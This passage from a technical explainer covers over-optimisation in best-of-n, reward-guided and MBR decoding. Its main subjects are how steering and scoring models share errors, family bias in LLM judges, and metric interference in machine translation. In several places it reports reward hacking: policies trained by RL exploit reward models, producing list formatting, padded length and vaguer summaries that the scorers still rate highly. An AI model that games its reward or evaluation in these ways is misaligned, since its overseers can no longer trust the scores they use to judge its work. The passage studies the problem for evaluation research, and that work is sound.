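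The calibration needs true scores for the kind of texts that decoding chooses. At n = 256, half of the chosen texts come from the top 0.27% by steering score, and a random sample of 1,000 texts would include only about three from that range. A team could therefore measure the quality of typical texts very precisely and still miss the fault that matters at large n.

### Is best-of-n safe?

In recent theory, the answer depends on whether the goal is a high average reward or a high win rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the average true reward. They measure the steering model's error by ε², its mean squared error on texts from the base model. They also define a coverage number, C, which is how many times more likely an ideal method is than the base model to produce a text, averaged over the ideal method's texts. A large C means that the base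 model rarely writes those texts.

They prove that for C of at least 16, no method that only samples and scores texts can guarantee a shortfall from the ideal below ¼ × √(C × ε²). With C = 16 and a typical error ε of 0.1, this bound is 0.1. With C = 64 it doubles to 0.2, because the method has to rely more on scores for texts the base model rarely produces.

Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee if the team tunes n and the ideal method never makes any text much more likely than the base model does. Keeping the increase in likelihood low on average isn't enough. At large n, best-of-n over-optimises whether or not this condition holds. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that penalises making a text much more likely than the base model does. Beyond a certain n, extra samples stop raising its steering score. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy didn't decline as n grew,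 while the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by judging it on win rate instead of average true reward. They argue that average true reward means little when people only ever compare texts. They also point out that tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the more complicated method in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They measure the steering model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two random base-model texts, and prove that with a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win rate that any method of this kind can guarantee.

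Evaluators can use one step of their proof to bound the true win rate of best-of-n against the base model. Since best-of-n makes no text more than n times as likely as the base model does, the win rate under the steering model exceeds the true one by at most n times this pairwise error. At n = 16, the win rate under the steering model is always 94%. If the pairwise error is 1%, the true win rate is at least 94 − 16 = 78%. If the error is 5%, the guarantee falls to 14%, which is too low to be useful.

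This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual result can be much better. In the normal model, the pairwise error is 25%, so the guarantee gives no useful bound once n reaches 4, yet the true win rate at n = 16 is 83%. A reward model that misranks one pair in four may work well with best-of-16, but we can't tell that from its accuracy alone.

The two goals differ on rare disasters, because one very large loss can dominate an average but counts as only one lost comparison in a win rate. If one reply in 200 gives harmful medical advice, the win rate falls by at most half a percentage point. A measure this insensitive to rare failures may be acceptable for a story generator, but a medical assistant needs one that reflects how bad the worst replies are.

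Best-of-n can still over-optimise when win rate is the goal, so Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from the top-scoring texts instead of always taking the top one. With 160 drafts, for example, a team could pick from the best 10. Choosing from the top sixteenth makes no text much more than 16 times as likely as in ordinary sampling, however many drafts the team generates. In the "Great question!" example, about 16% of replies would be faulty even with 1,000 drafts, compared with nearly all under ordinary best-of-1,000. The team still has to choose the group's size, and the results are theoretical, with no experiments.

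### Plotting preference against search strength

A result at one setting can't show whether a method is before or past its peak quality. In the table with the faulty replies, quality is 0.40 at n = 64 and would be almost the same at n = 2 (0.37). More searching would improve quality from n = 2 but reduce it from n = 64. Because the steering score is much higher at n = 64, a team that trusted it would search more there when it should search less.

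The team can check whether the steering score still tracks human preference by plotting both against n, the number of texts sampled per prompt, at values such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. They can draw 256 texts per prompt once and take random subsets for the smaller values, so only the ratings add much cost. Raters compare each chosen text with an ordinary one from the base model, without knowing n. If both curves rise, the search is still helping. If the score rises while human preference levels off, the extra computation is wasted, and if preference falls, n is too large.

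For reward-guided decoding, the guidance weight w takes the place of n. New texts must be generated for each weight, because changing it alters the token choices throughout a reply. The range of weights tested should start at w = 0 and extend beyond the setting the team plans to use.

Detecting a decline requires enough ratings. With 400 comparisons at each setting, a fall in win rate from 65% to 60% is only about one and a half standard errors. To check a suspected decline, raters can directly compare the texts chosen at n = 16 and n = 256. The setting with the highest human win rate probably benefited from some lucky votes, so the team should measure its final win rate on new prompts.

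## Does a scoring model from the same family give an independent check?

Many teams check the steering score with a second model, often one closely related to the steering model. Because the two models share some errors, the gain measured with the second model is usually still too high. The size of the overestimate depends on what the models have in common.

### Ways to be related

| Relation | Example |
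|---|---|
| Identical weights | In ARGS, one reward model steered the decoding and scored the replies. |
| Shared pretraining | Two reward models start from the same Llama model. |
| Shared preference data | The oracle in Alignment-Aware Decoding learned from the comparisons that trained the steering model, among others. |
| One trained on the other's outputs | The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues labelled the training data for their steering models. |
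| Shared developer | One OpenAI model steers the decoding and another scores the result. |

These relations overlap, and company names don't reliably identify them. A reward model that a university builds on Llama shares its pretraining with Meta's own chatbots, and two models from the same company may come from separate pretraining runs.

Preference training doesn't easily remove what a model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models leaned towards words about agency (pursuing one's own goals), and the Gemma-based ones towards words about communion (getting on with others). More preference data narrowed the gap, but one group of models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

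A steering model and a scoring model trained on the same preference data can also share errors, even if different developers built them. All four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) learned from the Skywork comparisons, in which several features only weakly related to quality appear at different rates in preferred and rejected replies. Two models trained on such data can both learn to use these features as a shortcut for judging quality.

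### How shared errors inflate the score

In the earlier example, quality q and the steering model's error e are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 raises the steering score by 2.50 and true quality by 1.25. Now let a second model score the chosen texts as q + f, where its error f also has a standard deviation of 1 and has correlation ρ with e. For texts with steering score s, the second model's average error is

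E[f | s] = s × Cov(f, s)/Var(s) = ρs/2

The average gain measured with the second model is therefore 1.25 + 1.25ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the errors are independent, the measured gain is 1.25, which is the true gain. It rises to 1.87 at a correlation of 0.5, and to the full 2.50 if the models have identical weights.

An error of this size can reverse the ranking of two methods. If a rival method improves true quality by 1.5 without using the steering model, the related scorer gives best-of-16 a gain of 1.87 and the rival a gain of 1.5, so the worse method ranks first.

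A more accurate scorer from the same family inflates the reported gain less. If f has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, with the same correlation of 0.5, the reported gain falls from 1.87 to 1.56. Adding more scorers from the family makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the inflation. Ten scorers whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the steering model's error each give a gain of 1.87 on average, and so does their mean.

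### Relatives of the base model

A different bias arises when the scorer is related to the base model, which wrote the text. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. They still found this effect when they separated the reward models by preference data.

*Who Judges Matters* measures the same tendency in LLM judges from four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Every judge compared replies from every pair of families, though none judged its own text. Each family's replies did better with the judge from that family than with the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect. The more obvious test, whether a judge scores its own family above the others, mostly measured which family wrote the best replies,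 so it made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judge models gave each token of same-family text a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61%. However, text that is easy to predict may also be better, so the adjustment may have removed some real difference in quality.

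As with self-preference, most of this bias cancels when two decoding methods use the same base model. But a judge that gives familiar text higher scores may still score one method higher because its output is closer to what the base model would normally write. That would lower a strongly steered method's score, whereas a scorer related to the steering model would raise it. A scorer can be related to both the base model and the steering model. For example, the ARGS reward model started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B whose text it scored. The two biases then have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

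### Pretraining the same model five times

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The runs used the same text collection and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same human comparisons, again varying only the seed.

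This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest models ranked 71.4% of summary pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

They used these models to run best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations from HH-RLHF. They scored the chosen texts with the steering model, with models from the same pretraining run, and with models from the other four runs. The table shows how much the average reward rose from a single draw to the largest n, which was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

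| Task and reward-model size | Steering model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

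Gains measured by scorers with different pretraining were 19% to 26% smaller than those measured by the steering model, compared with only 6% to 12% smaller for scorers with the same pretraining. The scorers with the same pretraining therefore detected about a quarter to three-fifths as much inflation. Larger reward models didn't solve the problem. For summaries, the gap between the steering model and scorers with different pretraining was 20% at the smallest model size and 24% at the largest.

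Even the scorers from other runs shared the steering model's architecture, text collection and human comparisons, so their figures are probably too high as well. The normal example gives a rough idea of how much. For the largest summary models, scorers with different pretraining showed 76% of the steering model's gain, which in that example corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5. Scorers with the same pretraining showed 89%, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.8. If the example applied, more than three-quarters of the false gain would also appear in the scores from a model with the same pretraining. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody measured the true quality of the texts.

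Pairs of the largest reward models also often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. They picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't, compared with about 6% by chance.

#### What averaging could and couldn't fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should lead to a better choice of text. In the normal example, averaging five steering models with independent errors would raise the true gain of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.61. If the correlation between each pair of models' errors were 0.5, the gain would rise only to 1.40.

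Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern with ensembles of five reward models. The table gives win rates against ordinary samples from the base model, scored with a larger T5 reward model.

| Steering | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

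PaLM 2, the separate judge, also rated the ensembles above single models on both tasks. The further benefit of varied pretraining was statistically significant only for summaries.

The ensembles didn't help with faults that all five members shared. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, which changed the language model more than best-of-n did. Training with the dialogue ensemble raised the share of replies written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. With the summary ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these vaguer summaries, which contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

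These runs also suggest that a scorer gives inflated scores when it shares preference data with the reward models used in training. Scoring with PaLM 2 revealed more over-optimisation than scoring with the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same comparisons as those reward models. PaLM 2 also differed in pretraining and architecture, so the data may not be the only reason.

### Splitting the preference data

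In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. This takes much less compute than pretraining a model five times. They used one reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning and the other to score it. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

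The early agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the split separated only the last of the reward models' three training stages. The models were pretrained on general language, then trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally trained on the crowd workers' comparisons. Even in that last stage, both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the shared pretraining may have led the test to understate over-optimisation, which fits their finding that scorers with shared pretraining miss much of the inflation.

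Bai and colleagues warned that the two models might fail in the same way. They considered it more rigorous to have people compare versions of the assistant from different points in training. When they did this with later models, crowd workers saw a significant improvement, but their ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions.

### When one model learns from another

A scorer may also favor text from a model that was trained on text written by the scorer or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the training data were the same model, one had inherited from the other, or both belonged to the same family.

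In the main experiment, three "teacher" models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each teacher's answers. They then compared the students in pairs on 1,305 test prompts, with the three teachers as judges.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with its rival's teacher. For each student, subtract the average of its win rates under the two judges from its win rate under its own teacher, then divide by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results, expressed as a percentage. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, each averages 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%.

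With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. At that score, two evenly matched students would each win about 62% of comparisons under one judge and 38% under the other. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures only differences between judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could both overrate the same style and still score near zero.

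Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

By this measure, an older model from the same company thus gave a fairly independent check, while a model trained on the judge's answers was almost as compromised as the judge itself.

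Much of the bias came from style. In a later version of the test, the score for the GPT and Gemini students was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% after another model rewrote the replies to remove their distinctive style, and to 9.8% after a rewrite that removed their formatting. The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' text. They identified it at about chance accuracy, whereas a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

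#### From training to steering

In best-of-n, the steering model has much less influence over style because it only chooses among texts that the base model wrote. The closest result in *Preference Leakage* comes from DPO, where GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better of two replies to each prompt and the student learned from those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a split of about 53% to 47% between evenly matched students.

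That is encouraging, but choosing between two replies is a weak search. In the T5 experiment with the largest summary models, the gap between the steering model's score and that of scorers with different pretraining grew from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64. So a small bias at n = 2 doesn't mean the bias will be small at a large n.

Some token-level methods are more like training on another model's text. GenARM, for example, adds its reward model's log probabilities to the base model's at every token, so the reward model's phrasing can enter the output directly. A judge from the same family may give that phrasing higher scores and also make the same errors as the reward model.

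### Is a different developer enough?

A judge from another company won't have identical weights and usually won't share a pretraining run, but it may still make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

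On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

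Teams that choose the strongest available model as their judge may not get an independent check, because strong models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own developer.

Multiple-choice errors aren't the same as errors about preference, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when judges compared pairs of replies. He tested nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 pairs with known answers, and converted the correlation between their errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

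effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel had nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.44, making their votes equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel chose the better reply 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation averaged 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. On the pairs of replies, sharing a developer added more to the correlation, 0.11. The panel included only two pairs from the same developer, so neither estimate of the family effect is precise, but the high correlation across developers is based on many more pairs.

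Other studies found that changing the judge's developer made almost no difference. In *User as Code* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged 7,700 answers that Gemini 3 Flash had judged. The main rankings stayed the same, even though a Gemini model had also written the answers. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a GPT judge and a Claude judge ranked five systems in the same order, and the GPT judge did not favor GPT's answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge rated its own family 2.78 percentage points lower than other judges did.

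The first two results come from tasks with largely factual answers, which leave little room for preference. The story-feedback task depends more on preference, and its result shows that family bias isn't universal. But none of these comparisons tested whether a judge could detect text that a related model had selected from many candidates because the text scored high.

Which outside model works best as a check may also depend on the type of error. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes tests in which a second model audited a Qwen judge that had seen misleading cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. Another Qwen model recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. Models from other families could do better, but none was the best auditor for every bias.

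### Why agreement can't settle the question

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share. A team therefore can't measure a scorer's independence just by checking how closely its scores match the steering model's. If every scorer gives long replies higher scores, the scores would look the same whether length made the replies better or all the scorers overrated it.

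In the best-of-16 example, suppose the two models' scores each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1.5. These figures fit the case described earlier, in which quality has a variance of 1, the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the true gain is 1.25. They fit equally well if quality has a variance of 1.5 and the errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5. The true gain is then 1.87, equal to the gain measured with the second model.

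A less similar second model isn't necessarily a better check, because low agreement can also mean that one of the models measures quality poorly. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside scorers from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one scorer evidently measured the quality of the open-ended replies poorly, but the scores didn't show which. In the best-of-16 example, human ratings of the selected texts could distinguish a true gain of 1.25 from one of 1.87, if the raters didn't share the models' errors.

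## Evidence from machine translation, where metrics steer and score

Machine translation offers the most direct test of whether a steering model's score reflects human judgment. Developers train translation metrics on human ratings, much as they train reward models on human comparisons. Researchers use the same metrics to choose translations during decoding and to grade the results. Professional translators can check both the translations and their scores against the source text, which gives them a firmer basis for judging than someone comparing two chatbot replies usually has.

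The main neural metrics, COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are language models fine-tuned to predict human ratings by comparing a translation with a human reference. Other neural metrics, such as CometKiwi, use only the source and the translation. These quality estimation metrics work much like reward models, because they can score a new text that has no reference. BLEU and chrF are older and simpler. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF counts the character sequences.

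### A large gain by the metric, none by the raters

Kovacs and colleagues drew their 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and ran MBR decoding with many steering metrics. Raters then marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, using the MQM grading scheme. The baseline was greedy decoding from the same model.

MetricX estimates the MQM penalty, so a lower score is better. When MetricX steered the decoding, its average estimate fell from 1.58 to 0.656. A minor error adds 1 point, so the predicted improvement was nearly one minor error per segment, but the raters found no such improvement. In general, translations chosen with a single metric were no better than greedy ones.

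Using a different neural metric for evaluation didn't solve the problem. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics also overrated translations selected with another neural metric.

For example, suppose a customer writes in Chinese that an order has not yet shipped, and the base model's samples include "My order has not yet shipped" and "My order will ship shortly". The second is fluent and on topic, but it turns a complaint into a promise. If a neural metric gives little weight to "not yet" and rates the second version slightly closer, on average, to the other samples, MBR decoding selects it. Another neural metric trained on similar ratings may also score it higher, while a translator would mark a major error, which carries a 5-point penalty.

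A few such mistakes can cancel many small improvements. If MBR decoding introduces one major error in every 20 sentences, the average penalty rises by 5/20 = 0.25, which offsets the benefit of removing a minor error from every fourth sentence. A metric that misses the major errors would measure only the benefit.

An ensemble of metrics may still choose the right translation. One way to combine metrics with different scales is to rank the candidates under each metric and average the ranks. Suppose two metrics rank the wrong translation, "will ship shortly", first among four candidates and the right one, "has not yet shipped", second, while a third ranks them fourth and first. The wrong translation has an average rank of 2.0 and the right one 1.67, so the ensemble chooses the right one. In the human evaluation, one of the ensembles that Kovacs and colleagues tried beat greedy decoding. This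 was one success among several methods, so it needs confirmation on new sentences.

Each translation had only one rater, which makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose the difference between two methods' penalties on the same segment has a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 400 segments, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.15. A real gain of 0.2 would often go undetected, but the 0.9 gain MetricX predicted would be six standard errors. The human ratings are therefore much better evidence against a gain as large as predicted than against a small one. A single rater is common even in WMT's MQM data. For 2022, *REBEAL* (2026) lists one rater per segment for English–German and English–Russian, and three for English–Chinese.

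### Earlier raters preferred MBR output

Two years earlier, translators had judged MBR decoding more favorably. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) were the first to run MBR decoding with neural metrics. They trained conventional translation models between English and German, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and hired nine professional translators to mark errors under MQM. The table compares the results with beam search and with a human translation. The BLEU and BLEURT scores are for English–German, and the BLEURT version is 0.2.

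| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM penalty, English–German | MQM penalty, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

For English–German, steering with either version of BLEURT led to significantly fewer errors than beam search. The outputs' BLEU scores were 5 and 9 points lower, so anyone relying on BLEU would have rejected them. BLEURT scores correctly showed an improvement over beam search but greatly overstated it. They placed the human translation above beam search, as the raters did, but placed both BLEURT-steered outputs above the human translation, even though its error penalty was less than a quarter of theirs.

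The two versions of BLEURT also show why a metric is a poor check on translations chosen with a closely related metric. Each version wrongly scored the translations chosen with the other above the human translation. Version 0.2 gave 77.1 to the translations chosen with version 0.1 and 75.6 to the human translation. Version 0.1 gave 43.9 to the translations chosen with version 0.2 and 37.1 to the human translation.

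Freitag and colleagues anticipated this danger. They warned that MBR decoding might find translations unlike those the metric was designed to score, and that high metric scores for such translations might not mean high human ratings. They therefore included a human evaluation.

Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, extended the human tests to four language directions by adding Chinese–English and English–Chinese. They sampled candidates after discarding tokens with probabilities below a small threshold, epsilon. Professional translators again preferred the MBR output to that of beam search. Rating every setting would have cost too much, so the researchers used BLEURT to choose which settings' outputs the translators rated.

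### Have base models become too good?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that base models have become so fluent that MBR decoding has less to fix. The 2022 paper gives an example of the errors older models made. A German sentence said an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", meaning that people could have seen it coming. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", while human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". Decoding with a metric that favours natural English can improve on a translation like that.

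The German–English results in the table fit this explanation. The baseline's penalty was only 0.345, or about one minor error in every three sentences, and was slightly lower than the human translation's. MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 reduced the penalty by 0.07, which was not statistically significant, while the reduction for English–German was 0.37. BLEURT's own score still rose by 3.0 points for German–English.

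The earlier best-of-16 example, in which half of the gain in score was real, shows why a better base model can make the steering score more misleading. Suppose that a better model's samples vary only half as much in quality (a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1), while the steering model's error stays the same:

gain in steering score = 1.77 × √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.97

gain in true quality = 1.97 × 0.25/(0.25 + 1) ≈ 0.39

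The gain in score falls by about a fifth, from 2.50 to 1.97, but the real gain falls by more than two-thirds, from 1.25 to 0.39. A team that tracked only the score could easily miss that the method was no longer worth using.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test. The study used best-of-n, which translation researchers call reranking, with CometKiwi as the steering model and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments per model size on a scale of 0 to 100. The human reference translations scored 73.5.

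| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The gain shrinks as the base model improves, roughly as the fluency explanation predicts, but it doesn't disappear. These gains look larger than those in the other studies because the baseline is a single random sample instead of a greedy translation. Random sampling probably hurts small models most, so it may also account for some of the shrinkage. The scores are also noisy because they come from 50 segments, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored slightly below those of the 3-billion-parameter model.

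Metrics also seem to be poor at distinguishing between good translations. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three neural metrics on translations from 37 systems in the WMT25 competition. When two translations of the same text differed in human score, each metric gave the one people preferred a higher score only 56% to 58% of the time. Among the translations that people had rated best for each paragraph, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX but only 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A hand-made combination of the three did no better than MetricX alone.

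Fluency can't be the whole explanation, though, because an ensemble did beat Gemini's greedy translations. The 128 samples evidently included better translations, but single metrics didn't select them often enough. The studies also differ in their languages, metrics and baselines, so the change between 2022 and 2024 may have several causes. Most likely, better base models reduced the possible gain, and the metrics' errors then cancelled much of the rest.

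### When the metric picks the wrong language

In one case from the same reranking study, more search made translations much worse. For English–Icelandic, chrF++ (a variant of chrF) fell substantially as n grew for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics kept rising, including those not used for selection.

Tan and colleagues traced this to translations that switched into other languages. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, the single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 1,024 samples scored 0.80, but it was in Chinese apart from its first two letters. It conveyed much of the source's meaning, which is presumably why a multilingual metric scored it so highly, but it was useless to an Icelandic reader.

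This is a real counterpart to the rare fault in the "Great question!" example. Here the drop in the old string-matching metric correctly indicated worse translations, whereas the drop in BLEU on English–German in 2022 was misleading. A fall in a string-matching score is therefore a reason to read the translations, but it doesn't show whether they got better or worse.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the general problem a name, metric interference, and a formal definition. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

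score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ may be M itself or a metric whose errors correlate with M's. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, for example when it is used to select training data. Pombal and colleagues found stronger effects from MBR decoding than from data selection.

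The main decoding experiment used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, with 20 candidates per sentence. The table shows average scores for English–Chinese, where the effects were clearest. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Steering metric | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
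| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

COMET, BLEURT and chrF scores are each highest when that metric is used for steering. COMET rose by 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite a published conversion by which people should agree with a COMET lead of that size more than 90% of the time, but they warn that interference probably makes this an overestimate. BLEURT's score fell slightly under COMET steering, and COMET's fell under BLEURT steering, whereas the neural metrics agreed on the other three language pairs.

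LLM judges had the same problem. In Chinese–English translation, steering with Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text, raised the average Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Steering with a second judge, InstructScore, raised the average InstructScore by 1.21 points, while steering with Prometheus raised it by only 0.08.

#### A third of the segments

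To find the source of the inflation, Pombal and colleagues compared translations segment by segment, starting with greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model and a 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's translations were better without any steering. On more than 70% of segments, COMET and chrF ranked the two translations the same way.

They then compared COMET-steered and greedy translations from the smaller model. COMET and chrF still agreed on about 63% of segments, but on roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell, leaving only about 4% where the reverse happened. If the metrics merely had random errors, the disagreements would have been more evenly split. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET tended to rise.

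Since chrF can misjudge good translations that use different words from the reference, the researchers repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT24. They compared two strong systems, GPT-4 and a COMET-steered Tower model, with four others that hadn't used COMET. The same distortion appeared. For a given lead in human score, COMET tended to give the steered system a larger lead than it gave GPT-4.

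A steering metric's score can still be useful for studying the search. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) used COMET both to steer MBR decoding and to measure how much each sentence gained from up to 1,024 candidates. About 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates. The base model's uncertainty about its next token was the best early predictor of which sentences would gain most. With one base model, its correlation with the gain was 0.69 for MBR decoding and 0.43 for reranking, which used CometKiwi to steer and COMET to score. The researchers acknowledge that using COMET for both purposes in MBR decoding may explain part of the difference.

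### Predicting an undistorted score

Pombal and colleagues also proposed a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates the score a translation would have received from the interfering metric if that metric hadn't been used to choose it. The method needs no human ratings. It first uses COMET and four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) to score translations from an unsteered system. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learns to predict the COMET score from the other four. For the steered system, this prediction replaces the actual COMET score.

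Suppose, with invented figures, that unsteered translations with a certain set of scores on the other four metrics usually score about 86 on COMET. If a steered translation has the same four scores but gets 89 on COMET, MINTADJUST adjusts the 89 to about 86. This removes inflation that appears only in COMET, but not an error that all five metrics share, because the other four scores are then too high as well.

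The test used human ratings from WMT24 for 11 language pairs and covered every comparison between the COMET-steered Tower system and another system. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is higher when a metric ranks two systems as people did, with similar statistical confidence. It equals 1 minus the difference between the p-values from the metric's scores and the human scores, averaged over the comparisons. The second column includes only comparisons with three strong systems: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

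| Scoring method | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (the steering metric) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

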